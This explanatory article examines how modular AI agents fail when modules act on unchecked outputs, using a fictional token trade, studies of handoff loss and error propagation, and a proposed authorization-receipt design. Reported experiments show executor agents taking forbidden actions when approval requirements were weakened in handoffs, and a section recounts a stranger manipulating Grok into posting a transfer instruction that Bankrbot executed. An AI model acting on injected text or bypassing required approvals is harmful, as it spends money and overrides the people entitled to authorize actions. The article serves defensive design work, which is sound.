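# How AI Agents Fail When One Module Acts on Another Module's Unchecked Output

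## What a modular agent is and why acting on unchecked results is risky

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as producing text, such as searching a database, editing a file, placing an order or sending a payment. A modular agent divides a task among several parts called modules. Some modules gather and analyse information, others make decisions, and at least one changes something outside the system. Each module passes its result to the next, and the simplest design has the next module use that result without checking it. This works when the result is right, but if it is wrong, out of date or missing something important, the module at the end of the chain still acts on it.

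A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given an input (the prompt), it writes a continuation. By itself it can only write text, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. Tools are functions that let it take actions and get new information. The developer lists the available functions in the prompt, such as one that returns the current price of an asset. To use a function, the model writes the function's name and arguments in an agreed format. An ordinary program detects this request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This exchange is called a tool call. The model then continues from there and may make another call.

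*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding program the harness; other writers call it scaffolding. The model writes requests and the harness carries them out, so the model never deals directly with the exchange or the bank. A request to buy 5,000 units has the same format as a request to buy 500, and the harness will run either one unless somebody has written a rule that distinguishes them.

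Definitions of "agent" vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude developer Anthropic, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, reserves the word for systems that adapt their decisions as they go, and calls a fixed sequence of language-model steps a workflow. It adds that errors cascade through workflows too, so the distinction matters little here.

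### Why builders split an agent into modules

One model with all the tools and instructions could do the whole job, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to try that first. Developers usually split the job among modules because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and its answers tend to get worse as the window fills with irrelevant material. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The full order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments). A separate lookup module can read all of it and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, which in Anthropic's sample code consists of the order's status and purchase date. The support module receives only this summary, which keeps the rest of the record out of its context.

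Another reason to split an agent into modules is specialisation. According to Anthropic, a model with more than about twenty tools often struggles to pick the right one. Some instructions also conflict, since a brainstorming module needs freedom while a compliance module has to follow rules rigidly.

Modules can also differ in their permissions. Claude Code, a programming tool, lets a main model delegate work to helper modules, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each helper has its own instructions, tools and permissions. The built-in helper for exploring a codebase can read files, but the harness denies it the tools for writing and editing them. Restricting permissions matters even more when money is involved, so it is unwise to give spending power to a module that reads arbitrary web pages.

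Splitting an agent into modules has drawbacks. In Anthropic's tests, systems with several agents typically processed three to ten times as much text as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and the company saw teams lose context at each handoff. It therefore advises against dividing successive phases of the same work between agents. In an account of its own research product, Anthropic also describes tasks with many dependencies between agents as a bad fit for multi-agent systems for now. A trade is such a task, because the order depends on its size and the size depends on the analysis. Keeping the trade in one module preserves context, but splitting it lets the builder limit each module's permissions. When the last step spends money, limiting permissions will often matter more, and the builder then has to accept the handoffs.

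### Words from markets and blockchains

An *order* is an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of an asset. A *position* is the amount of an asset that a trader holds or owes from earlier orders. A *stop-loss* is a standing order to close a position once the price reaches a set level, to limit the loss.

A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator who can reverse an entry. A *token* is a unit of value on that ledger. A *wallet* is the software or device that holds the secret keys an owner uses to sign transactions, and anyone who can use the keys can spend the funds. A *smart contract* is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. Smart contracts cannot look up outside information, so a *price oracle* supplies them with prices. *Slippage* is the difference between the price a trader expected when placing an order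 and the price the trader gets.

### A trade in three modules

Suppose that a small fund keeps $200,000 in its wallet, in a token that tracks the dollar, and wants to put no more than 5 percent of that, or $10,000, into any one purchase. It is considering a token with the symbol XYZ. (Fund and token are both fictitious.)

At 14:00 the research module looks up XYZ on an exchange's website, reads a week of news and reports that XYZ trades at $20.00 and that the outlook is positive because trading volume has risen all week. The decision module divides $10,000 by $20.00 and writes an instruction to buy 500 XYZ. The action module gets a quote of $10,000 for 500 XYZ from a trading contract on the blockchain. It allows for 1 percent slippage, so the purchase will fail if the cost rises above $10,100. Then it signs the transaction with the wallet's key and sends it.

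| Module | What it receives | What does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The request to assess XYZ; read-only access to websites and prices | The wallet's balance; how much money will depend on the report; when the trade will happen |
| Decision | The report; the fund's value; the 5 percent rule | The pages behind the report; searches that failed or that the research module never ran |
| Action | The instruction to buy 500 XYZ; a live quote; use of the wallet's key | The report and its price; the reasons for the trade; the 5 percent rule |

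Gaps like those in the right-hand column are normal in working systems. A helper in Claude Code usually starts with an empty context, without the earlier conversation or the files the main model has already read. Anthropic explains that the main model writes the helper a task message and gets back only a summary. Reid and colleagues note that when a central module hands out the work, the other modules generally cannot see the full task.

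### Three ways a result can be bad

An intermediate output can be false when the module writes it. If the research module misplaces the decimal point and reports a price of $2.00, the decision module correctly divides $10,000 by $2.00 and gets 5,000 XYZ. The action module requests a quote for 5,000 XYZ and gets $100,000 (in practice somewhat more, since such a large purchase pushes the price up). The wallet holds enough, so the module signs, and half of the fund is now in XYZ instead of a twentieth. The slippage limit does not prevent this, because it compares the final cost with the quote, and the quote was accurate. The quote reflected the correct price before the money left, but no step compared that price with the reported one.

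Reid and colleagues tell a similar invented story about a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then buys materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. Reid and colleagues say that a language-model agent typically accepts flawed input without question, whereas a human colleague might have stopped at the odd figure. They offer this as a general observation, without a measured rate.

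An output can be false even when no model has made a mistake. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.199, a helper whose run ended on a server error or a usage limit could return the error message as if it were its findings. Anthropic has since changed this, and the main model now gets a report of the failure.

An output can also be stale, meaning it was true when written but is out of date when used. XYZ did trade at $20.00 at 14:00, but the decision module runs once an hour, and by the time the order goes out at 14:50 the price has reached $30.00. The 500 XYZ cost $15,000, or 7.5 percent of the fund, which breaks the 5 percent rule even though every module did its job correctly. The positive outlook may also be out of date, which is harder to notice because there is no live quote to check it against.

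The output can also be true and current but incomplete. Suppose the price is $20.00 and volume has risen all week, but the report omits that a lock-up ends the next morning, after which early investors can sell as many XYZ as are now in circulation. The research module may not have searched for the date, or it may have found it and dropped it from the summary. The decision module receives the same few lines in either case. Reading the price again just before signing would expose both the misplaced decimal point and the 50-minute-old price, but it wouldn't reveal the lock-up, because every figure in the report is correct.

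Whether a report is complete depends partly on who will use it. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports after a blackout that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. An engineer would have understood this from the one word, but the agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

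### What "unverified" means

An intermediate output is unverified if nothing has compared it with a source independent of the module that wrote it. Some checks don't make this comparison. Asking the research module whether it is sure produces a second answer based on the same reading. A rule that the price must be a positive number accepts $2.00 even if that price is wrong. A reviewing module that judges only whether the report is well argued doesn't compare it with anything outside the report.

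For a related reason, agreement between modules is weak evidence that they are right. Reid and colleagues warn that agents sharing an underlying model can fail on the same inputs at the same time, and their consensus then looks like reliability. The value of a check depends on where it gets its information. A ten-line script that fetches the price from a second exchange verifies the price if the second exchange does not copy the first. A far more capable model that rereads the original web page can catch a misreading of the page, but not a mistake in the page itself.

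In a decent system, most unverified outputs are probably right, so checking them would usually change nothing. This is a large part of why builders leave the check out.

### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

If a chatbot wrongly tells a person that XYZ costs $2.00, the person can still catch the mistake before acting on it. Somebody who follows the token will notice at once, and somebody who doesn't will probably see the real price when they go to buy. Some financial systems keep this human check on purpose. TradingAgents, a research system that van Duijn and colleagues describe in their textbook, imitates the staff of a trading firm with analyst and trader modules, and it advises a human manager to buy or sell. Sending the same output to a module that signs transactions removes the manager's check, which usually nobody had listed as a safeguard. The textbook recommends that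 agents pause for human confirmation before high-stakes steps such as financial transactions.

The other difference is that an answer can be corrected, but an action may be only partly reversible, or not reversible at all. The fund with 5,000 XYZ can sell 4,500 of them, but it pays fees twice and gets whatever the price is by then. The factory might cancel some of its trucks. A blockchain payment to the wrong address comes back only if the recipient returns it.

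Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, a random sample of its customers' traffic from late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. But a person "involved in some way" may have approved the task without seeing the facts behind it. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a bad edit is usually easy to undo, so the average is a poor guide to payments. One group of calls, which traded cryptocurrency for profit, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest in the sample, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

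People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the model more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable for programming, where the user can restore an earlier version of a file, but it doesn't protect against a single bad transfer, which the blockchain may have recorded before anyone looks.

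## How a finding turns into an instruction at the handoff

Suppose the research module in the XYZ trade writes in its working notes, "At 14:00 one exchange's figures showed volume up for a seventh day, which may mean positive momentum, unless a single trader is behind it." Its report shortens this to "Momentum looks positive," which leaves out the caveat about a single trader. The decision module exists to write orders, so it turns the report into "Buy 500 XYZ," an order for $10,000 of the token.

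The report left out the source (one exchange), the time (14:00), the condition about the single trader and most of the doubt. The order left out the rest of the doubt. The decision module also added the judgement that XYZ was worth buying at $20.00, which nothing in the research showed. Anyone who reads the log later will see an order that follows research and will probably assume that the research supported it.

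### What the next module cannot see

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this loss comes from the form of the handoff. The receiving module needs a single query, tool call or order. The sending module therefore sends the same "buy" whether it slightly favoured buying or was almost certain, and the receiver cannot tell which. Confidence laundering is the paper's term for what happens when an uncertain decision arrives in a definite form and the next module relies on it more than it should. In the paper's tests, the receiving models were less overconfident when the result came with some signal of uncertainty.

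A builder can attach a confidence score to a finding, but a score of 60 percent doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. The price source may have been doubtful, the request ambiguous, or two articles in disagreement, and each of these calls for a different response. *LProp* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in agents, adds that a score leaves out the alternatives a later module would need to revise the decision. Describing them all in words makes the message longer, which the builder wanted to avoid by splitting the agent. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal numerical state instead, but this is hard for a builder who rents a model over the internet and sees only its text.

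Losing a condition is more serious than losing a degree of confidence, because a condition can remain in the wording and no longer have any effect. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated office tasks in which some approval was missing, such as a security review required before a document left the company. A reviewing module that had the full policy identified the missing approval in all 1,296 runs they analysed. A separate model call then wrote the handoff, and an executing module chose an action without access to the policy.

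The executor took a forbidden action in 60.8 percent of runs when the handoff left the approval for someone downstream to sort out, and in none when the handoff included the full restriction. In one example, the handoff still mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the executor acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

Sun and colleagues also repaired damaged handoffs to see which part mattered. In one test, without any repair, the executor took a forbidden action in 81.2 percent of runs. Naming the missing approval reduced this only to 73.4 percent, whereas adding an explicit label to stop reduced it to zero. These rates probably overstate the danger in a careful system, because under the executor's standard instructions, caveats alone were no reason to stop. In another test, instructing the executor to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from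 85.2 to 1.6 percent, even though the handoffs were still damaged. But a later module that receives the same handoff without that instruction would still be at risk of taking a forbidden action.

### True statements that give no permission

Even if the handoff loses nothing and every statement in it is correct, the system may have no permission to act. This is the main point of *Context Is Not Authority*, by Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026). The paper uses "context" to mean everything an agent has to go on, such as market signals, documents and earlier conversation, and "authority" to mean permission to make a particular claim or take a particular action at a particular moment. Context can help establish authority, but it cannot replace it.

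A truck sale in *Bank-World* (2026), a set of test tasks for banking agents, shows the difference between a finding and an instruction. The seller reports a payment of $48,000, but the signed bill of sale contains a $1,450 credit for tires, which leaves $46,550. An agent can calculate that total correctly and still not know how the customer wants the money divided, so the total doesn't authorise a payment to anyone.

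Tang and colleagues describe six ways in which financial agents mistake context for authority. The XYZ order is a case of *signal hardening*, in which a soft signal becomes a stronger claim than the evidence allows. Their example is a momentum signal that becomes "buy now". The same thing happens in risk control when a research note about rising risk in one industry becomes a hard investment limit before anyone reviews it.

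In *evidence staleness*, the agent uses information that was correct but has since expired. For example, it might take a snapshot of a portfolio, rebalance the portfolio, and then use the old snapshot to calculate how much it can still borrow. In *authority drift across turns*, the agent reuses an earlier conclusion instead of an earlier fact. A recommendation to buy may be sound in the morning, but if the agent repeats it word for word after bad news at noon, it needs a new justification.

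Confident prose can also hide gaps in the evidence, which Tang and colleagues call *coverage debt hiding*. For example, after a strategy is tested on past prices, an agent writes that "backtest results suggest" a profit without mentioning that nobody estimated slippage.

In *receipt misuse*, a module treats a genuine record of one action as permission for another. For example, a trading system reserves money for a planned order and records the reservation. A module later cites this record as permission to send the order, although the system checked neither the live price nor the risk limits when it reserved the money.

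Finally, in *dialogue-to-policy deployment*, a model turns a person's remark into a rule. Suppose a manager says "relax drawdown checks for institutional accounts after-hours". Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its peak. The remark doesn't specify over what period to measure the fall, how to recognise an institutional account, or how to undo the change. Two models could turn it into different rules that both look reasonable.

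The list doesn't include frequencies, so a builder can't tell from it which of the six to worry about most. Several can also occur together. For example, an XYZ order sent at 14:50 based on the 14:00 report would be both hardened and stale.

### A receipt for one exact action

Tang and colleagues propose a control layer called SAGE-Fin, which sits between the modules that suggest actions and the programs that carry them out. Applied to the XYZ purchase, it would work roughly like this:

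1. Ordinary code turns the suggestion into a typed proposal, a record with fixed fields for the kind of action, its content and scope, the level of permission it needs and the evidence that this kind of action requires. A live trade may need a fresh price, risk controls, estimates of liquidity and slippage, backtests and the user's authorisation. The code rejects any text that it cannot convert.
2. The system compares the required evidence with what it holds and lists everything missing, stale or invalid. This list is the coverage debt. Some gaps block the action, and others lower the level of permission, which runs from "blocked" through diagnosis, education and simulated trading up to a small live trade. The evidence, the state of the account and (where the builder includes it) the state of the market each set a ceiling, and the lowest ceiling applies. Strong momentum therefore cannot make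 up for a missing slippage estimate.
3. If nothing blocks the purchase, a trusted program issues a receipt for it. The receipt contains a hash of the exact order, which is a short code computed from the order's contents that changes if the contents do. It also names the account, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold. A receipt for 500 XYZ does not fit an order for 5,000. Nor does a receipt for reserving the money, because the program that sends orders accepts only receipts of its own type.
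4. Just before the order goes out, the code rebuilds the proposal from current information and checks the receipt again, which makes this step a commit guard. If a condition no longer holds, the receipt is void, and the proposal has to go through the process again.

Afterwards the system compares the result with what it authorised. If the trade overshot its limits, the system allows less next time.

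This design would catch some of the errors in the XYZ example. An order for 5,000 XYZ would fail any check that compared its cost with the fund's 5 percent rule, and a 50-minute-old price would fail a freshness check. The lock-up is harder to catch because the system would detect the missing date only if somebody had put lock-up dates on the list of required evidence, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not determine what belongs on that list. Their guarantees also assume that the data feeds and clocks are right and that every action passes through the gate.

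The prototype also lets a receipt authorise the same order twice, which matters for payments, although it stops a receipt from authorising a different order. Preventing this reuse would take a register of used receipts, which Tang and colleagues have not built. Without one, the fund could end up with 1,000 XYZ on a receipt for 500.

### What the tests of the design measured

Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases and the correct decision for each. They generated 576 of the cases by combining settings such as the age of the data, the size of the position and the wording of the claim. Their reference program and their prototype both reached the expected decision in all 616, and the prototype passed 22 further tests. Because the same people wrote the rules and the answers, the perfect score shows that the code meets its specification. It doesn't show whether the gate makes agents safer or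 how many sound trades it would refuse.

Weaker versions of the design approve some of the 587 cases that the full rules reject. A fixed checklist approves 294 of them, and a version that checks receipts when it issues them but not when the action happens approves 61. These proportions depend on which cases the team chose to write, so they are not error rates. In eight cases, conditions got worse after a valid receipt was issued, and only the final recheck stopped the action.

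These runs used no language model. The inputs were already structured, so the runs did not test turning a model's prose into a typed proposal that means the same thing, which may be the hardest step.

The evidence from real use is thin. Tang and colleagues describe three failures of an older customer-service system at an unnamed digital-asset platform. The system repeated an earlier answer after the conversation had moved on, quoted an account-specific fee without up-to-date information about the customer's fee tier, and pushed a closed inquiry forward without establishing where it should go. A second analyst confirmed that the older system had caught none of the three. The claim that SAGE-Fin would have caught them was inferred afterwards from its rules. All three failures concern answers to customers, not trades.

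The answer-checking part of SAGE-Fin later went into service on the platform. Tang and colleagues report a strongly positive review by a separate operations team, but give no figures. One of the six authors works at Binance, a crypto exchange, and another at a bank. An independent test on real cases, with outsiders deciding which actions were wrong, would be stronger evidence than any of this.

### Grok and Bankrbot

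The best-documented case of a system treating a model's words as permission comes from cryptocurrency. Grok is a chatbot that publicly answers posts on the social network X. Bankr's Bankrbot carries out transactions when instructed in ordinary language, including in posts on X. On 4 May 2026 a stranger got Grok to publish a reply containing a transfer instruction for Bankrbot. In response, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok to the stranger's address. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* locates the weakness in the "handoff from language to authority".

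Estimates of the transfer's value differ. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives the most specific figure, about $174,000 at the time, despite its headline. CryptoSlate puts it between $155,000 and $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. DRB's price collapsed straight after the transfer, according to Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, so a valuation made even slightly later would be much lower.

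The wallet's permissions were unusually loose. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and considers whoever controls the account to control the wallet. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered this one. A developer quoted by Cryptoast countered that Bankr had operational control because its software executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed. According to BeInCrypto, the stranger gave the wallet a membership token shortly before the transfer, which unlocked the full transfer functions. If so, an outsider could widen the wallet's permissions without the consent of anyone responsible for it.

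Bankr had faced this problem before. In March 2025, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from the trading fees the wallet had earned. Bankr then announced that it would stop responding to Grok, as Peaster (2025) reported in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*. After the 2026 transfer, 0xDeployer explained that an earlier version of the agent had blocked Grok's replies, but that a complete rewrite had left out the block.

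0xDeployer said that 80 percent of the funds came back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20 percent with the token's community. But according to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force says the stranger offered to return the 80 percent only after the community had found out his personal details. Either way, the recovery depended on finding and persuading a person after the money had gone.

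Bankr has since put back a stricter block on Grok and now lets account owners stop replies on X from triggering transactions. The new setting addresses the underlying flaw more directly, since blocking Grok doesn't stop other models that post in public from triggering payments. Even without an attacker, a chatbot that explained how Bankrbot works and included a sample command could, in principle, have triggered a payment.

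Checking where the instruction came from would not have helped, because it really did come from Grok's account. Nobody checked whether anyone entitled to spend the money wanted this payment to go to this recipient. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing each payment's recipient and amount with limits registered in advance, so that the result doesn't depend on how somebody persuaded the agent. Tang and colleagues' scheme would have allowed Grok's reply to serve as a proposal, but not as a receipt.

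### Whether structured messages solve the problem

Bankrbot's instruction clearly stated the amount, the token and the recipient. That is a reason to be cautious about the common advice to replace free text between modules with structured messages. These are usually written in JSON, a text format with named fields, and come with a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each one accepts. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, allows plain text, structured data or both in one message, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

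Passing a claim in a structured record helps it keep its meaning. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested claims that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted. Each claim went through five models in a row, and each model summarised it for the next. With the same model at every stage, 63 percent of claims kept their original meaning when passed as plain text, compared with 97 percent when passed in a structured record that included the claim's source, evidence and support status. With five different models, the figures were 31 and 96 percent. The models were small, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the source information from the effect of giving the claim its own field, which a model can simply copy.

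Sun and colleagues found something similar for restrictions. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2 percent of them and led to forbidden actions in 31.9 percent of runs. Summaries that kept the fixed fields weakened 27.8 percent of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions.

But a record can preserve a false claim as well as a true one, and Cao and Dou state that their framework does not verify anything. The values that models put into the fields are often wrong from the start. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four open models turn 300 restaurant requests into structured orders. The best model followed the schema every time, but only 81 to 83 percent of its orders were right. Another also followed it every time and got about 31 percent right. This second model accepted an order it should have refused, from a customer who wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries. Strictly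 enforcing the schema made almost no difference to either model's correctness.

Larger models show the same gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models could extract facts from documents into JSON. Most followed the schema nearly every time, but the best model got only 83.0 percent of the values right on ordinary text. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Newer models with reasoning switched on would probably do better, but a schema would still accept a wrong nationality or price of the right type.

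Structured output can make the problem worse. Shi and colleagues point out that a value in a JSON field looks as if somebody has validated it. Small models also have trouble producing valid JSON. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model produced broken JSON 30 to 40 percent of the time, and the next module then received JSON fragments mixed with loose text, without the original question. The same model had almost no trouble with plain text, which the paper recommends for models of that size.

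With a capable model, the reason to use structured messages is that ordinary code can check them. A free-text report can leave out the time of a price without anyone noticing. If the schema requires the time, leaving it out causes an error, and a few lines of code can reject a price that is 50 minutes old. Having the harness fill in the time and source is safer than having the model do it, because the harness made the tool call and has both on record. One model in Cao and Dou's mixed chain passed on the complete source information only 64.6 percent of the time. The price itself still needs to be checked against a second source.

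## How errors add up along a chain of modules

The XYZ trade passes through three modules, and any of them can make a mistake. In a longer chain, mistakes can start in more places. Reliability engineers estimate the effect with Lusser's law: when every part has to work and the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole system works is the product of the chances that each part works. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies this law to agents. The law gives a useful first estimate, although errors in real chains often violate its assumptions.

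### The formula with and without checks

Suppose a chain has n steps and each step is right with probability p. The whole chain is right with probability

pⁿ

If each module in a chain of ten is right 98 percent of the time, the whole chain is right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so it fails on almost one task in five.

Now add a check after every step that catches and repairs a share c of the errors. A step then ends wrong only if the module makes an error (probability 1 − p) and the check misses it (probability 1 − c). The chance of both is (1 − p)(1 − c), so the chain is right with probability

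(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

In a five-step chain where each step is right with probability p = 0.95, the whole chain is right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, if nothing is checked. If each step has a check that corrects an error with probability c = 0.75, the chance that a step ends wrong falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the chain is right with probability 0.9875⁵, or about 0.94.

In this formula, a check that repairs three quarters of the errors has the same effect as a module that makes a quarter as many. The O'Reilly article's own arithmetic doesn't support its claim that improving individual agents does very little for a system without checks. The better argument for checks is that adding one is often easier than finding a model that makes a quarter as many errors.

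Many checks can stop the run but can't repair errors. The table compares these checks with ones that can repair errors, for the same five steps, assuming that each check looks only for errors made in its own step.

| Design | Right result | Wrong result | Run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Checks that repair errors | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Checks that stop the run | 77.4% | 5.2% | 17.4% |

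Stopping produces no extra right results, but it removes most of the wrong ones. That is often enough for a module that spends money, since a missed purchase usually costs less than a purchase ten times too large. It is less helpful if the chain's job is to close a losing position, because stopping leaves the position open. The figures also don't count false blocks, which would stop some of the sound runs.

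The least certain number in the formula is c, the share of errors that validation catches. O'Reilly's example assumes 90 percent, which raises the success rate of a ten-step chain from 82 to 98 percent. But the validation O'Reilly recommends first mostly checks fields, types and ranges, so it catches missing prices far more reliably than wrong ones. The builder therefore has to measure c separately for the errors that would cause a loss.

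### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of tasks are so confusing that all five modules fail on them, and that every module succeeds on the rest. Each module is still right 95 percent of the time, but the whole chain is now right 95 percent of the time too, rather than 77 percent. Shared weaknesses therefore make an unchecked chain more reliable than the formula predicts, but they also make checks less effective, because a checker that fails on the same tasks as the module won't catch the module's errors on those tasks.

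The formula also treats every error as permanent, although a later module sometimes notices a mistake and corrects it. Let r be the probability that a module turns a wrong input into a right output. If the current result is right with probability x, the next one is right with probability

x × p + (1 − x) × r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0, this gives the same 0.77 after five steps. With r = 0.3, it gives 0.87 and levels off near 0.86 as the chain grows.

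The size of r depends on what information the receiving module has access to. In the XYZ trade with the misplaced decimal point, the decision module received only a short report, so it had almost no chance of detecting the wrong price. That one early error made every later step wrong, even though the later modules added no errors of their own.

This makes p hard to measure. A builder who scores each module's output in the running system would record three failures for the XYZ trade, and multiplying the resulting success rates would count the same error three times. Testing each module alone on clean inputs avoids the double counting, but it doesn't show how the module handles a damaged input.

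### What happens to a false claim

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims from one model to the next. They ran 500 chains on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, half with two models and half with three. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into factual claims and scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and by asking a language model to judge it. The average of these scores is the hallucination score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

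In the three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last because errors shrank far more often than they grew. At each handoff, the next model corrected 35.2 percent of the tracked claims, weakened 19.4 percent and passed on 21.3 percent with the error unchanged. It made 7.3 percent worse, dropped 11.4 percent, introduced errors into 3.8 percent that had been true and changed the meaning of 1.6 percent. The correction rate of about a third is close to the r = 0.3 in the calculation above.

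Factual accuracy nevertheless fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this partly to the dropped and spoiled claims, since a model can lower its hallucination score by writing less. This is dangerous in a trading report, because if a module deletes a doubtful sentence about a lock-up, the report contains fewer unsupported claims but nothing prompts the decision module to look up the date.

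Part of the fall in the score also comes from which model went last. In the main runs, the average for each position matches the average for one particular model to the last digit, so GPT-5.3 must have written every first answer and LLaMA-3-70B every third one. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so putting it at the end of a chain improved its score by 0.08 or 0.09. That is a fairer estimate of the chain's effect than the full drop of 0.15.

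A single model that could retrieve documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the three-model chain's. Its hallucination score was worse, at 0.352, but accuracy probably matters more when a module is about to use a figure. Every model in the chain could also read the original question and all the previous answers. Many agents lack this advantage, and a module that receives only a summary has less information for correcting errors.

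### Predicting the spread from local measurements

Running every possible error through a whole system takes a lot of computation. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements of single modules can predict how far an error will spread. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. A language model then scored how much each module's input and output differed between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

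Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), describes each module with two maps, which are tables of numbers fitted to these measurements. The input-assembly map, A, estimates how much of the change in the incoming material reaches the module's input. The agent-response map, M, estimates how much of that change survives in the module's output. If f stands for the changes in everything that feeds into the module, the predicted change in its output is

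x_out = M × A × f

In a simplified case with one kind of error, if 80 percent of a change reaches a module's input and the module passes on half of that, 40 percent remains in its output. After three such modules in a row, 0.4³ or about 6 percent remains. A module can also enlarge a change, so that its factor is above 1. Where several paths lead to the same module, REPA adds their contributions. The full maps also account for one kind of error turning into another, as when a false fact leads to an irrelevant answer.

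Yu and colleagues tried REPA on six workflows:

- a sequential chain
- parallel modules that vote
- a debate
- a hierarchy
- a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds
- a mesh, in which modules exchange results along many connections

They fitted the maps on one set of questions and made predictions for others, using only the size of the inserted change and the layout. They then ranked the test conditions by predicted effect and compared that ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 across three models. Direct regression, which maps the inserted change to the final output and ignores the modules in between, averaged 0.47.

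REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. A builder could therefore use it to find the weaker of two designs, but not to calculate how often either would lose money. The scores measure how much the text changed, not the probability of a wrong answer. The scoring model was also given information about the inserted error and told to ignore it, which may have influenced its scores. All three models answering the questions came from the Qwen family.

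REPA can also help a builder decide where to intervene. When researchers disabled one module, a version of the method that subtracts the damage inherited from earlier modules located the fault in 77 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when using local changes alone. In another test, giving retrieved documents to a single module chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while increasing the amount of text processed by 16 percent.

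Most of those 19 points may come from having documents at all, since the test never tried giving them to a randomly chosen module. Giving the documents to the module REPA picked worked better than giving them to the modules at the start of the workflow, on all three models and with less text, which is better evidence that the choice of module matters. Giving them to every module used far more resources and was clearly more accurate on only one of the three models.

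Yu and colleagues found that putting a false fact into one module's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while putting it into material that several modules shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points. This may be the paper's most important result for anyone building a trading agent, because a wrong price feed that every module uses would be a shared error of this kind.

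### Estimating which module is wrong

REPA needs paired runs with errors inserted on purpose. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the execution trace, the record of an ordinary finished run, to estimate how likely each module's output is to be wrong. Some earlier methods could not account for a module that spots and corrects a mistake, because they assumed that a risky sender can only make the receiver riskier.

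The IE-Prop (Interaction-Effect Propagation) method estimates two effects on the receiver's risk for every handoff, one if the sender was right and one if the sender was wrong. Both depend on the text of the exchange, including what the receiver did with the message. IE-Prop weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk and adds the result to an estimate based on the receiver alone. It adds them on a log-odds scale, where adding a positive number raises the probability and adding a negative number lowers it.

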